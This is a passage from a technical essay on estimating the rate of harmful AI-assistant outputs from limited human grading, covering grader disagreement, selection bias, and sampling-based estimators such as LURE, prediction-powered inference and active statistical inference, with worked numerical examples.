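A log that predates the launch of a voice mode or the assistant's release in Indonesia lacks some kinds of deployment prompt. This violates positivity, the second condition. For prompts unlike any graded output, the prediction falls back towards the general average m₀, so the estimate will be too low if the missing prompts are riskier than average.

For example, if 5% of deployment prompts are in a language missing from the pool and have a harm rate of 6%, while all other prompts have a rate of 1%, the deployment rate is 1.25%. A model that applies the 1% rate to the new language underestimates the deployment rate by 0.25 percentage points, more than the target margin of 0.2. Without assumptions about the missing prompts, the company could say only that the deployment rate is between 0.95% and 5.95%, because anywhere from none to all of that 5% could be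 harmful.

The company can check for missing prompts without human grades. It can train a classifier to tell pool prompts from recent deployment prompts, then read the prompts it confidently assigns to deployment. If the classifier does no better than chance, the two sets look alike, at least in the features it uses.

Harm probabilities can change while the features stay the same. Users share phrasings that get around a model's refusals, so an old pool will tend to understate the harm from people who are trying to cause it. Changing the system prompt could raise or lower the rate. The company can detect these changes only slowly, by collecting fresh grades from deployment. If the regression model predicts a 1% harm rate and the true rate has doubled to 2%, the company needs nearly 1,000 random deployment grades for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

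### Verdicts that affect one another

The third condition is the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). In medicine, it means that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. In harm grading, it means that a grader's verdict on one output must not depend on what the grader saw before.

Active sampling can change the grades themselves because it changes what graders see. About 10 of every 1,000 outputs in the queue are harmful under uniform sampling, compared with about 74 under Neyman allocation with the 80% judge. A grader might let a mildly harmful output pass after a run of shocking ones, or might come to expect harm and become suspicious of everything. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, but the company can measure it by placing the same outputs in several graders' queues, early for some and late for others, and comparing the verdicts. Shuffling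 the queue and hiding the judge's scores from graders should reduce the effect.

SUTVA also requires the measurement to mean the same thing throughout. If the company revises its grading guidelines halfway through, grades from before and after the change measure different quantities.

### Duplicates and repeat users

Outputs in a log also depend on one another. Thousands of users may paste in the same viral prompt, and one user may contribute 40 turns of a single conversation. This dependence does not bias a uniform sample's estimate of the logged share or invalidate its standard error, because random selection works for any fixed pool. But it adds uncertainty about the future rate. If one determined user produced half of the 1,000 harmful outputs, next month's rate could fall to 0.5% because that person left.

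An interval for the future rate should therefore account for the number of users as well as the number of outputs. If the company grades five turns from each of 200 users, and grades from the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the grades were independent. The standard error rises from 0.31 to 0.47 percentage points.

Near-duplicates also make the held-out test unreliable. If one copy of a viral prompt is in the fitted data and another is held out, the model will predict the second well without having learned anything that applies to other prompts. Because graders give most copies the same verdict, the fitted noise variance will be too low for other outputs. The remedy is to keep all copies, and all turns from one user, on the same side of the split. If the answers are nearly identical too, the company can also grade one copy and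 give it the weight of the whole group.

### How much graders disagree

Even a perfect regression model can only predict what graders will say. How often graders agree about harm varies widely across recent studies. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two people disagreed on 32 of 720 English outputs, or 4.4%. Their kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 depending on the model and language. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, reports 94.4% agreement on whether 500 prompts were harmful, with a kappa of 0.82. On that basis, a single person labeled the other 10,254.

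Disagreement is much greater for harms that depend on judgement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares labels of intent on conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful test requests. Three people did not all agree on 2% of conversations for hate speech, 4% for harassment and 30% for non-violent crime. Three language models given the same written definitions disagreed on only 8% for non-violent crime, but they could still agree on a wrong label.

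*DisaBench* (2026), which tests for harms to disabled people, has an average kappa of just 0.31. Graders disagreed about 143 of 525 pairs of prompts and responses. Among the pairs they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth rater settled the disputes and called 57 of them harmful, which brought the rate across all 525 pairs to 23.6%. The rate would have been about 13% if every dispute had counted as safe and 40% if every dispute had counted as harmful, so the rule for settling disputes matters far more here than the choice of which outputs to grade.

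Disagreement among graders also depends on which model produced the outputs. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), graders agreed fairly well on outputs from GPT-4o and Qwen Omni but less on outputs from GPT-5 and several Claude Sonnet models. The paper attributes the lower agreement to real ambiguity in the outputs, not to careless grading. A company comparing an old model with a new one therefore can't assume that grading errors will cancel out.

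### When graders wrongly flag 1% of safe outputs

These studies mostly use prompts chosen for their potential to cause harm. In ordinary traffic, graders' false alarms distort the rate just as a judge's do. Suppose a careful expert panel would call 1% of outputs harmful, and the company's graders catch 90% of those and wrongly flag 1% of the safe outputs. The graders would then report a harm rate of 1.89%.

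More than half of the outputs graders call harmful are safe. Uniform sampling, Neyman allocation and the estimand-directed rule choose which outputs to grade but don't change what a grader says about them, so with enough grades a sound estimate based on any of them will approach 1.89%. Grading the entire pool would also give 1.89%. With 9,500 grades from uniform sampling, the interval would run from about 1.6% to 2.2% and exclude the true rate.

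False alarms also reduce the savings from better sampling. A few grades are enough to estimate the harm rate among unflagged outputs when almost all of those grades are "harmless", but false alarms add noise to this large group. The table uses the 80% judge and graders who catch 90% of harm. The savings factor is the number of grades uniform sampling needs divided by the number Neyman allocation needs for the same precision.

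| Safe outputs that graders wrongly flag | Measured harm rate | Savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 1.00% | 2.6 |
| 0.5% | 1.40% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 1.89% | 1.4 |
| 2% | 2.88% | 1.2 |

If the company knew that graders catch a share r of harmful outputs and wrongly flag a share f of safe ones, it could recover the true rate as (measured rate − f) / (r − f). With a measured rate of 1.89%, an r of 90% and an f of 1%, this gives 1%. But the result is very sensitive to f. It would be 1.55% if f were 0.5%, and 0.44% if f were 1.5%. To estimate an f of 1% to within 0.2 points, the company would need expert verdicts on about 9,500 safe outputs, which is as much work as the original problem.

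A much cheaper option is to send only the outputs that a first grader flags, about 19 in every 1,000, to two more graders, and count an output as harmful if at least one of them agrees. This requires 38 extra grades per 1,000 outputs. If the graders' errors are independent, it lowers the measured rate from 1.89% to 0.91%.

Independence between graders' errors is a strong assumption, though. *Improving Labeling Consistency* found two systematic errors among human labellers, and an answer that misleads one grader may well mislead the next. Regrading removes random mistakes but not those caused by a shared misreading of the guidelines.

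The 1.89% figure is correct if "harmful" means "an ordinary trained grader would call it harmful", but it may be an error under another standard. The company should choose its standard before it starts, because it may otherwise be tempted to choose the one that gives the lower number.

### The argument of Robins and Ritov

A more fundamental objection to the regression-integral estimate applies even when every grade is correct. Robins and Ritov argued in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models* (1997) that methods based purely on the likelihood have serious problems when the chance of observing an outcome depends on many variables. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible version of the model, and Bayesian methods combine it with a prior.

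The version in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (Robins and Wasserman, 2012) closely resembles harm grading. Each of 1,000 cases has 100,000 input variables x and a yes-or-no outcome that is expensive to measure. The researcher randomly decides whether to measure each outcome, using a probability π(x) that is known because the researcher chose it. The goal is to estimate the overall share of "yes" outcomes.

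A standard solution is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each measured outcome by π(x), the case's chance of being measured, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten cases. The estimator is unbiased no matter how complicated the outcomes are, as long as π(x) is never close to zero.

A Bayesian instead puts a prior on θ(x), the probability of a "yes" at x, and multiplies it by the likelihood. Each measured outcome contributes θ(x) to the likelihood if it is a "yes" and 1 − θ(x) if it is a "no". The coin flips contribute factors of π(x) and 1 − π(x), but these are known constants and cancel out. The posterior therefore doesn't depend on the sampling probabilities π unless the prior does.

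Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent. With such an estimator, no sample size guarantees an estimate close to the truth for every possible θ and π. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that good performance over repeated samples therefore conflicts with the likelihood principle, under which all the evidence in the data is in the likelihood.

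Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, give a short proof that needs only one input variable. In terms of harm grading, it goes like this. Divide the range of the variable into so many tiny cells that almost no cell contains two prompts. In one half of each cell, an output has a 75% chance of being graded, and in the other half 25%. Which half gets which probability varies from cell to cell with no pattern. Now compare two possible assistants:

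- The first has a 62.5% chance of harm on every prompt.
- The second has a chance of harm equal to the chance of grading, so its harm rate is 50%.

For the second assistant, three quarters of the grades come from the half-cells with a 75% chance of harm. The harmful share of its graded outputs is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, the same as for the first assistant. Anyone who ignores the sampling probabilities cannot tell a harm rate of 50% from one of 62.5%, however many grades they collect. Dividing each grade by its output's sampling probability gives the right rate for both assistants.

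The proof relies on an unusual correlation between harm and the chance of grading, but active sampling creates that kind of correlation on purpose. Under Neyman allocation with the 80% judge, graded outputs are harmful far more often than outputs in the pool as a whole. If the regression model's features did not indicate which outputs the judge had flagged, and did not otherwise predict harm, the estimate would be around 7.4% instead of 1%.

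### The Bayesian replies

Christopher Sims, the economist in Robins and Wasserman's title, replied that the example fails because it allows θ to be arbitrarily rough. If θ is smooth, a grade at one point gives information about nearby points. Ritov and colleagues agree that when θ is smooth enough, the Bayesian estimate works and beats Horvitz–Thompson. Robins and Wasserman answer that with many variables, θ would have to be "very, very, very smooth", and that assuming this introduces a large bias. For harm grading, this suggests that a regression on the judge's score and a few topics is fairly safe, but one on a thousand-dimensional embedding is not.

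Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, offers some intuition for why a prior can bias an average. The prior pulls each noisy estimate towards a central value, which usually makes it more accurate. But when the estimates are averaged, random errors partly cancel, while small biases in the same direction do not. If the prior lowers all 100,000 predictions by half a point, few people would notice the error in any single prediction, but the estimated harm rate would also be half a point too low.

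*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) makes the objection in Bayesian terms. Selection bias here is the average outcome among measured cases minus the average among all cases, which is 6.4 points in the example of the 80% judge. Linero shows that with many variables, a prior that treats θ and π as unrelated amounts to believing, before any data arrive, that this bias is almost exactly zero. Few people who use a judge to find harmful outputs would knowingly accept that prior. For a Gaussian process with the exponential kernel described earlier, the prior variance of the bias can shrink exponentially as the number of variables grows.

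The data may not correct it either. Linero simulated 200 cases with 1,000 variables and estimated a treatment effect with a linear model. When the model ignored selection, its 95% intervals contained the true effect 12% of the time in one setting with selection bias and 0% in another with more bias. Adding a variable that summarised the selection process raised coverage to 95% or 96%. When there was no selection bias, adding the variable increased the typical error from 0.08 to 0.11. Linero also found that strong correlations among the variables reduce the problem, which may help with embeddings.

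The same fix is easy for harm grading because the company knows its sampling probabilities exactly. It can add a separate term to the regression that depends only on the sampling probability, or on the judge's score that determines it. The term should be separate because the score would have little influence if it were simply added to an embedding with a thousand dimensions.

Other Bayesians respond by making the prior depend on π. Ritov and colleagues construct a prior that reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate almost exactly, but show that it gives inconsistent estimates of other quantities, such as the average outcome among cases with a high π. The company would then get a correct harm rate for the whole pool but possibly a wrong one for the outputs it considered most suspicious. Much of the appeal of the regression-integral estimate was that a single fit could provide several rates.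 Robins and Wasserman call such constructions "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would use them when the simple estimator is available.

*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) keeps the prior unchanged, computes the posterior as usual, and then uses the known sampling probabilities to estimate the population average from the posterior. The result is nearly the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. On this view, a posterior describes the model's parameters, and connecting them to a real population always requires outside information about how the sample was obtained.

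One reply doesn't use the selection probabilities. It relies on a prior, proposed by Li in 2010, that treats all the values of θ as interchangeable, so the estimate is close to the plain fraction of "yes" outcomes among the measured cases. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, tested this estimate in simulations with 1,000 values of θ and samples of 100. When selection was unrelated to the outcome, the mean squared error of Horvitz–Thompson was three to eight times that of Li's estimate. A variant of Horvitz–Thompson that divides by the sum of the weights had about twice the error of Li's estimate.

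But Li's estimate was too high when cases with a high θ were more likely to be measured. Datta and Polson's formula gives the bias as the covariance between θ and π divided by the average π, which is about 5 points on a true value of 50% in their simulation. Active sampling creates this covariance by design, so Li's estimate would be a poor choice for the company, despite its low error in the other case.

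The dispute over whether these methods are truly Bayesian makes little practical difference here. Ritov's main example of an honest prior that ignores π, from the paper with Bickel, is a student survey whose designers used everything the university knew about the students. A statistician learns nothing from the sampling plan about how many students are firstborn children. But when a company sets π from a judge's score, a high π means that the output looked suspicious, so any reasonable prior for harm should depend on π.

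None of these repairs helps if the company always grades the output with the highest acquisition score, as the basic estimand-directed rule does. Some outputs then have no chance of being selected, and weighting the graded outputs cannot correct for leaving them out.

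## Correcting the estimate with known sampling probabilities

The company can use the regression model to predict harm for every output and average the predictions. It then adds a correction based on how wrong the predictions were for the outputs that people graded. If the company picked those outputs at random, with probabilities it knows, the corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the regression model is.

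Consider a pool of four outputs, two of them harmful, so the harm rate is 50%. The model's predictions average only 30%. The company can afford one grade and holds a lottery for it, giving more suspicious outputs a better chance. If output i wins, the company reports

estimate = 0.30 + (Yᵢ − mᵢ) / (4qᵢ)

where mᵢ is the prediction for that output, Yᵢ is its grade and qᵢ was its chance of winning.

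| Output | Prediction | Grade | Chance of winning | Estimate if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 10% | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Paracetamol dose for a cat | 10% | 1 | 10% | 255% |
| Paracetamol dose for an adult | 30% | 0 | 40% | 11.25% |
| Instructions for picking a lock | 70% | 1 | 40% | 48.75% |

All four estimates are wrong, and one is impossible, but their average, weighted by the chances in the fourth column, is exactly 50%. Each correction is divided by qᵢ and occurs with probability qᵢ, so the qᵢ cancel in the average, leaving the average error of the predictions. This is the amount missing from the 30%. The weighted average is correct for any set of predictions, as long as every output with a wrong prediction has some chance of being picked.

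The 255% figure shows that an unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. With 1,000 grades, such extremes usually average out.

### Weighting the grades alone

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth proposed the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) in 2021. It lets a model decide which outputs to grade but leaves the predictions out of the estimate. The company draws outputs one at a time from those it has not yet graded. With N outputs in the pool and n grades, the formula given by Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, becomes

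estimate = (1/n) Σₜ vₜYₜ

vₜ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − t) × [ 1/((N − t + 1)qₜ) − 1 ]

Here Yₜ is the t-th grade and qₜ is the probability of drawing that output on that draw. If all remaining outputs are equally likely to be drawn each time, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the fraction of grades that are harmful. An output that was ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be under equal probabilities gets a weight of about a tenth. The factor (N − n)/(N − t) accounts for the pool shrinking as outputs are drawn, and it has little effect when the company grades 1,000 outputs out of 100,000.

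The 80% judge flags 2,000 outputs and catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the company gives flagged outputs 18% of its draws, as Neyman allocation would, each flagged output it grades gets a weight of about 0.11 and each unflagged one about 1.2. Of 181 flagged outputs graded, about 72 are harmful, and they count as 8 after weighting. Of 819 unflagged outputs graded, fewer than two are harmful on average, and they count as 2 after weighting. The estimate is therefore 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

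LURE gives an unbiased estimate of the share of logged outputs that are harmful under any drawing rule, even one that changes after each grade, provided that every ungraded output always has some chance of being drawn. The ideal rule would draw each output with probability proportional to its loss. For yes-or-no harm, that means drawing only the harmful outputs, which would require knowing them in advance. The practical rule draws in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss, which for yes-or-no harm is √p, where p is the predicted probability of harm. When harm is rare, this is almost the same as Neyman allocation.

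### Adding the predictions

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, does the reverse. It uses predictions in the estimate but samples uniformly. Zrnic and Candès use it as a baseline, and for a harm rate it is

estimate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − mᵢ)

The first sum covers the whole pool, and the second covers the graded outputs and weights their errors equally. The estimate is unbiased if the company fitted the model to other data. The usual interval's coverage approaches its stated level as the number of grades grows.

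Suppose the model predicts a 20% harm rate for flagged outputs and zero for the rest, when the true rates are 40% and 0.2%. The regression-integral estimate would be 0.4%, and more grades would not correct it if the model stayed the same. The corrected estimate would average 1%, with a standard error of 0.28 points after 1,000 grades. The standard error would be 0.26 points if the predictions were right and 0.31 without any predictions.

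Some predictions make the estimate less precise. If the company treats each flag as a prediction of certain harm, there are more wrong predictions than harmful outputs, and the variance is 40% higher than without predictions. The remedy is to multiply every prediction by a constant λ in both sums. With a large pool, the best λ is the covariance between predictions and grades divided by the variance of the predictions, which is about 0.4 for these flags. This gives the adjustment that Chaganty and colleagues analysed for uniform samples, with its savings factor of 1.46.

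Fitting a flexible regression to all 1,000 grades would break the requirement to fit the model to other data. The regression would match those grades closely, so the errors in the second sum would be near zero and the correction would barely change the estimate. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes cross-fitting, which avoids this problem while still using every grade. The company splits its grades in two, fits a model to one half and computes the correction on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results.

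### Combining predictions with uneven sampling

Active statistical inference, the 2024 method of Zrnic and Candès, uses the model for both purposes. The company flips a weighted coin for every output and grades output i with probability πᵢ:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ mᵢ + ξᵢ(Yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ ]

where ξᵢ is 1 if the coin sends the output to a grader and 0 otherwise. Because the coins are independent, the number of grades varies a little. A budget of 1,000 would usually produce between 940 and 1,060.

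The variance is

(1/N) × { Var(Y) + E[ (Y − m)² (1/π − 1) ] }

The first term exists because Zrnic and Candès target the average over the distribution that produced the pool, and the pool is only a sample from that distribution. This average is the future harm rate if the distribution doesn't change. In the running example, the first term contributes only 0.03 points. The second term is large when prompts with large errors have a small chance of being graded, so the best πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the error.

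If the predictions equal the true harm probabilities and the company uses the best πᵢ, the second term equals the ceiling from Neyman allocation, which is the best the corrected estimate can do.

The table applies these methods to the pool with the 80% judge, assuming the company knows the harm rates of flagged and unflagged outputs.

| Method | Sampling | Predictions used in the estimate | Savings factor |
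|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fraction | Uniform | None | 1.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Uniform | 1 if flagged, 0 if not | 0.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Uniform | 0.4 if flagged, 0 if not | 1.5 |
| LURE | Proportional to √p | None | 3.2 |
| Active statistical inference | Proportional to typical error | 40% if flagged, 0.2% if not | 3.4 |

With harm this rare, nearly all of the saving comes from choosing which outputs to grade. Adding good predictions to the estimate raises the saving only from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 3.4.

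Zrnic and Candès also have a sequential version, which goes through the outputs in a fixed order and updates the model as grades arrive. The company can use its grades to improve later predictions without introducing bias, because each prediction and each πᵢ depends only on earlier grades. Every term in the sum is then right on average, given everything that came before it. The interval is valid for large samples if the model and the sampling rule eventually stabilize. But the company can't go back to an output it skipped, even if later grades show that the output belongs to a risky group.

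### Drawing from the whole pool

A company that already holds all 100,000 outputs has no reason to accept that restriction. Two methods from 2026 let it draw any ungraded output at any time and use predictions in the estimate.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, from July 2026, applies LURE's weights to what is left of each grade after subtracting part of the prediction:

estimate = (1/n) Σₜ vₜ [ Yₜ − λ(mₜ − m̄) ]

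where m̄ is the average prediction over the pool. Since mₜ − m̄ averages zero over the whole pool, subtracting it doesn't shift the estimate. Setting λ to zero gives LURE. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, and the best chances are roughly proportional to the expected size of the bracketed term. If the company learns λ from the grades as they come in, it introduces a small bias that disappears as grades accumulate.

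Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for a strong predictor and λ = ½ as a cautious choice. They argue that λ = 1 lowers the variance when predictions and true losses have a correlation above 0.5 and vary by similar amounts. The 80% judge doesn't meet the second condition. Its correlation with the grades is 0.56, but it flags twice as many outputs as are harmful, so its flags vary more than the grades do. Under uniform sampling, λ = 1 would raise the variance by 40%, while λ = ½ would give a savings factor of 1.4.

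Their paper also proves that a confidence interval for this estimate has the right coverage in large samples. The proof covers LURE as a special case; an earlier bootstrap method for LURE had no such guarantee. The proof requires that every ungraded output's chance of being sampled stay above some fixed fraction of its chance under uniform sampling, or equal to it.

The other method comes from Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, published in October. It produces a complete estimate of the harm rate in every round and then averages the rounds. The estimate from round t is

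φₜ = (1/N) [ Σ graded Yᵢ + Σ ungraded mᵢ + (Yₜ − mₜ)/qₜ ]

The first sum uses the grades collected before round t. The second uses the latest predictions for the other outputs. The last term corrects those predictions using only the newest grade, weighted by the inverse of the probability of drawing that output. The company can refit the prediction model after every round, as long as it makes each round's predictions before seeing that round's grade.

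The average of the φₜ is unbiased for the logged share after any number of grades. An interval for the future rate needs an extra term, derived by Wu and colleagues, for the pool's sampling error. Their intervals are valid only for large samples. In their experiments, the basic formula sometimes underestimated the variance, so they recommend adding a correction that shrinks to zero as grades accumulate.

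An earlier version of Pro-Active Inference could draw the same output twice. In the running example, repeats would waste only about 12 of 1,000 draws, but they would matter much more with a pool of 5,000 outputs. The current version still weights every round equally in the average, which is a weakness because early rounds, when the model has been trained on few grades, count as much as later ones. In the experiments, the extra adaptivity sometimes reduced precision.

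### Turning a ranking into a lottery

All of these guarantees require random selection, so the company can't always grade the top-ranked output, as the estimand-directed rule does. It has to turn the acquisition scores sᵢ into chances:

qᵢ = (1 − ε) sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ + ε / N

The sampler makes a share ε of its draws uniformly at random, so even an output with a score of zero has a chance of ε/N of being picked on each draw. Zrnic and Candès set this share to one half by default in their sequential method. When they have old labels for similar data, they choose the share that would have given the lowest variance on that data.

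Mixing uniform sampling with the best uneven sampling reduces the savings only slightly. With the 80% judge, making half the draws uniform lowers the savings factor from 3.4 to 3.2, and making a tenth of them uniform has almost no effect.

If the company corrects its estimate, it should probably change the scores as well. The estimand-directed score is higher for outputs that resemble many others, but the variance of a corrected estimate depends on how wrong each prediction is. Grading an output that resembles many others reduces that variance only indirectly, by improving later predictions. With a constant-noise Gaussian process, the lottery would also save only about as much in the long run as proportional allocation.

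Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, prove a result that limits how far the company can phase out human grading as judges improve, even where the judge has a good record. In their setting, a platform repeatedly picks two language models and asks a person which gave the better answer, and an automated judge predicts the person's preference. If the chance of picking a given pair approaches zero, no estimator that is stable under small changes in the true rates can estimate that pair's win rate with an error that shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. This holds even if the judge is fixed.

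The same problem can arise with harm grades. Suppose the company chooses a medical answer for each grade with probability 1/√t, where t counts all the grades so far. After 10,000 grades, about 200 would be on medical answers, and after a million, about 2,000. The company would have collected 100 times as many grades overall, but the error in the medical harm rate would be only about three times smaller, instead of ten.

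The theorem allows estimates that improve more slowly, as in this example, and a perfect judge would be exempt. But people's verdicts are partly random, so no judge can predict them perfectly. Sargent and colleagues therefore keep a minimum chance for every pair:

π(a) = π_min + (1 − A × π_min) ρ(a)

where A is the number of pairs and ρ is whatever sampling rule the platform prefers. With ten topics in place of pairs and a minimum of 2%, the company would follow its preferred rule for 80% of its grades and spread the rest evenly over the topics. Sargent and colleagues find that a better judge allows a lower minimum for the same precision, and that this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments.

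### When an output thought safe is harmful

Giving every answer a small chance of being graded is enough to make the estimate unbiased, but the estimate may still be unusable. Suppose the model predicts that 10,000 recipe answers are almost certainly safe, and the company gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance of being graded, instead of the 1 in 100 chance under uniform sampling. Twenty of these answers are harmful, and they account for 2% of all the harm in the pool.

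There is a 0.2% chance that a person grades one of the twenty, which then counts as 10,000 harmful outputs and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. Otherwise the company misses all twenty, and the estimate is on average 0.02 points too low. These errors average out to zero, so the estimate is unbiased. But the twenty answers alone give it a standard deviation of 0.45 points, more than the 0.31 points for an entire uniform sample. The company would usually not see this problem in the interval, because it calculates the interval from the errors on graded outputs and would almost never have graded one of the twenty.

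Mixing the sampling scheme evenly with uniform sampling raises each recipe's chance of being sampled to about 1 in 200. Each sampled harmful recipe would then add 0.2 points to the estimate, and the twenty together would contribute a standard deviation of only 0.06 points.

When Ashouritaklimi and colleagues estimated the loss of image classifiers on two standard datasets, LURE was less accurate than random sampling. They think this was probably because the model used to score images for selection tracked the true losses poorly, which inflated the weights. Their own estimator was less affected because it subtracts predictions, which leaves smaller numbers for the weights to multiply.

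Mixing in a fixed share of uniform sampling is a crude safeguard, since the right share depends on how good the scores are. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, try to learn that share from data. They first label a batch of items and use it to fit a model of the squared prediction error, ê². They then search a path of sampling rules, from fully active (ρ = 0) to uniform (ρ = 1), for the one with the lowest estimated variance.

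This search is useless by itself if the company has set its chances in proportion to ê. The fully active rule then always looks best, because the same possibly wrong error model both designs the rule and judges it. Li and colleagues therefore assume that ê² may be off by some vector of errors e, and choose the rule that does best in the worst case:

minimise over ρ the maximum over e of Σ (êᵢ² + eᵢ) / πᵢ(ρ), with ‖e‖ ≤ c

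They set the size limit c by cross-validation. The less reliable ê² is, the larger c becomes and the closer the result is to uniform sampling. In theory, if the sample is large and the company can estimate the best ρ accurately, the variance is never higher than at either end of the path.

Li and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a deliberately wrong error model. There, 1,400 labels chosen by ordinary active sampling gave an estimate as precise as 1,213 chosen uniformly at random, while 1,400 chosen by robust sampling matched 1,491. The uniform baseline also used predictions, so robust sampling's 6.5% gain comes purely from choosing items better. On real tasks, including estimating how many news headlines contained misinformation, robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative and sometimes much better.

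They recommend a geometric path, πᵢ(ρ) ∝ πᵢ^(1−ρ), which beat a linear mix on survey data about a presidential candidate's approval. For rare harms, the linear mix may be safer, because halfway along the geometric path a harmful recipe would still count as about 1,000 outputs, compared with 200 for the linear mix. Like other pilot samples, the first batch of labels can also miss rare harms, since 200 random outputs have a 13% chance of including no harmful ones.

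Ma and Candès take a different approach with OPAL (Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels), from June 2026. They replace the fixed rule linking uncertainty to the chance of grading with a smooth curve:

π(x) = exp( −Σ_b β_b h_b(u(x)) )

Here u(x) is the model's uncertainty about x, the h_b are a few standard curve segments called splines, and the β_b set the curve's shape. A computer finds the β_b that minimise the estimated variance within the grading budget. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Because a few coefficients determine the whole curve, a single output with an extremely low uncertainty score can't get an extremely low chance of being selected for grading.

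The main test of OPAL used 19,596 chest X-rays to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under and over 40, when an expert could label only 10% to 20% of the images. OPAL was about as precise as random sampling with nearly three times as many labels, and it did better than sampling in proportion to uncertainty. In a simulation with one group four times the size of the other, 2,000 labels were equivalent to 3,500 when OPAL knew the true uncertainties and 2,750 when it had to estimate them. With estimated uncertainties, both uniform sampling with predictions and proportional sampling did worse than ignoring the predictions.

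These figures are not comparable with those for robust sampling, because the baseline for OPAL uses no predictions. Part of OPAL's advantage over proportional sampling may also come from the square root in Neyman allocation, which the proportional rule omits but OPAL's curve can learn. A company could apply the square root directly, without learning a curve.

Coverage was usually good, but on a protein dataset OPAL's intervals sometimes missed the true value too often with fewer than 500 labels. None of Ma and Candès's experiments used harm grades, and the outcomes were far more common than harm in the running example. Even triple-negative breast cancer, the subject of one test, made up 17% of its dataset.

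Smoothing also can't distinguish the harmful recipes from the safe ones if the model is equally confident about both, because they then have the same u(x). Protection against large weights therefore depends on the curve staying reasonably high at low uncertainty, which mixing with uniform sampling guarantees directly. For harm rates, a square-root rule with a fixed uniform share of between a tenth and a half seems the better default, because it is simple to audit and caps the weights without having to learn anything from a handful of harmful grades.

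### Correcting the judge's labels instead

In another approach, the company grades a uniform sample and focuses on modelling the judge's mistakes. Shen and colleagues use three unknowns: the harm rate θ, the share r of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and the share f of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. A human-graded output is harmful and flagged with probability θr, harmless and flagged with probability (1 − θ)f, and so on for the other two combinations. An ungraded output is flagged with probability θr + (1 − θ)f. They then choose the values of θ, r and f that make all the observed labels most probable.

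Without further restrictions, this is no more precise in large samples than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. Shen and colleagues improve on it for small samples by keeping r and f within bounds. They take the bounds from the human-graded sample, using intervals with a 75% probability of containing the true value.

Bounds make the estimate less variable but can bias it. If the company fixes r and f at wrong values, for example from an outdated validation study, grading more outputs won't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that an error in r has θ/(1 − θ) times the effect of an equal error in f. At a harm rate θ of 1%, a one-point error in f therefore has 99 times the effect of a one-point error in r.

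However, f is hard to estimate precisely enough. The 80% judge wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless outputs. From 1,000 uniform grades, the company would typically get bounds on f of about 0.9% and 1.7%. Since the judge flags 2% of the pool, the harm rate could then be anywhere from under 0.4% to about 1.4%, even if the company knows r exactly. That range is not much narrower than the interval from the 1,000 grades alone.

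The method did better in Shen and colleagues' experiments, which include one of the few tests on unsafe model outputs. They estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers in SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers with safety labels. The method's mean squared error was around 9% lower than that of the best competing methods. A version that estimated separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence cut the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce, although it also gave more human labels to the groups with the most uncertain error rates. Bounds seem most useful with one or two hundred expensive grades, when variance is a bigger problem than a small bias.

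When the chances are unequal, a company can use this method only if it weights each graded output by the inverse of its chance of being graded. Under Neyman allocation with the 80% judge, flagged outputs are heavily over-represented among the graded ones. Without the weights, the company would estimate that the judge catches 98% of harmful outputs instead of 80%, and wrongly flags 12% of harmless ones instead of 1.2%.

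## Savings measured in experiments

To measure how many labels a sampling method saves, researchers take a dataset whose labels they already know, hide the labels, let each method reveal a few, and compare its estimates with the true average. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Some report the reduction in squared error and others report the labels saved, but the two are nearly interchangeable because squared error falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of labels. If a method has 30% less squared error than uniform sampling, it needs about 30% fewer labels to reach the same error.

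*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well a language model does on tasks with known answers, as did Liu and colleagues. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) did the same with help from other models' results. Kher and colleagues counted the prompts on which a model behaves reliably, and Wu and colleagues estimated averages in datasets ranging from incomes to malware. None of these studies used human grades of harm as labels.

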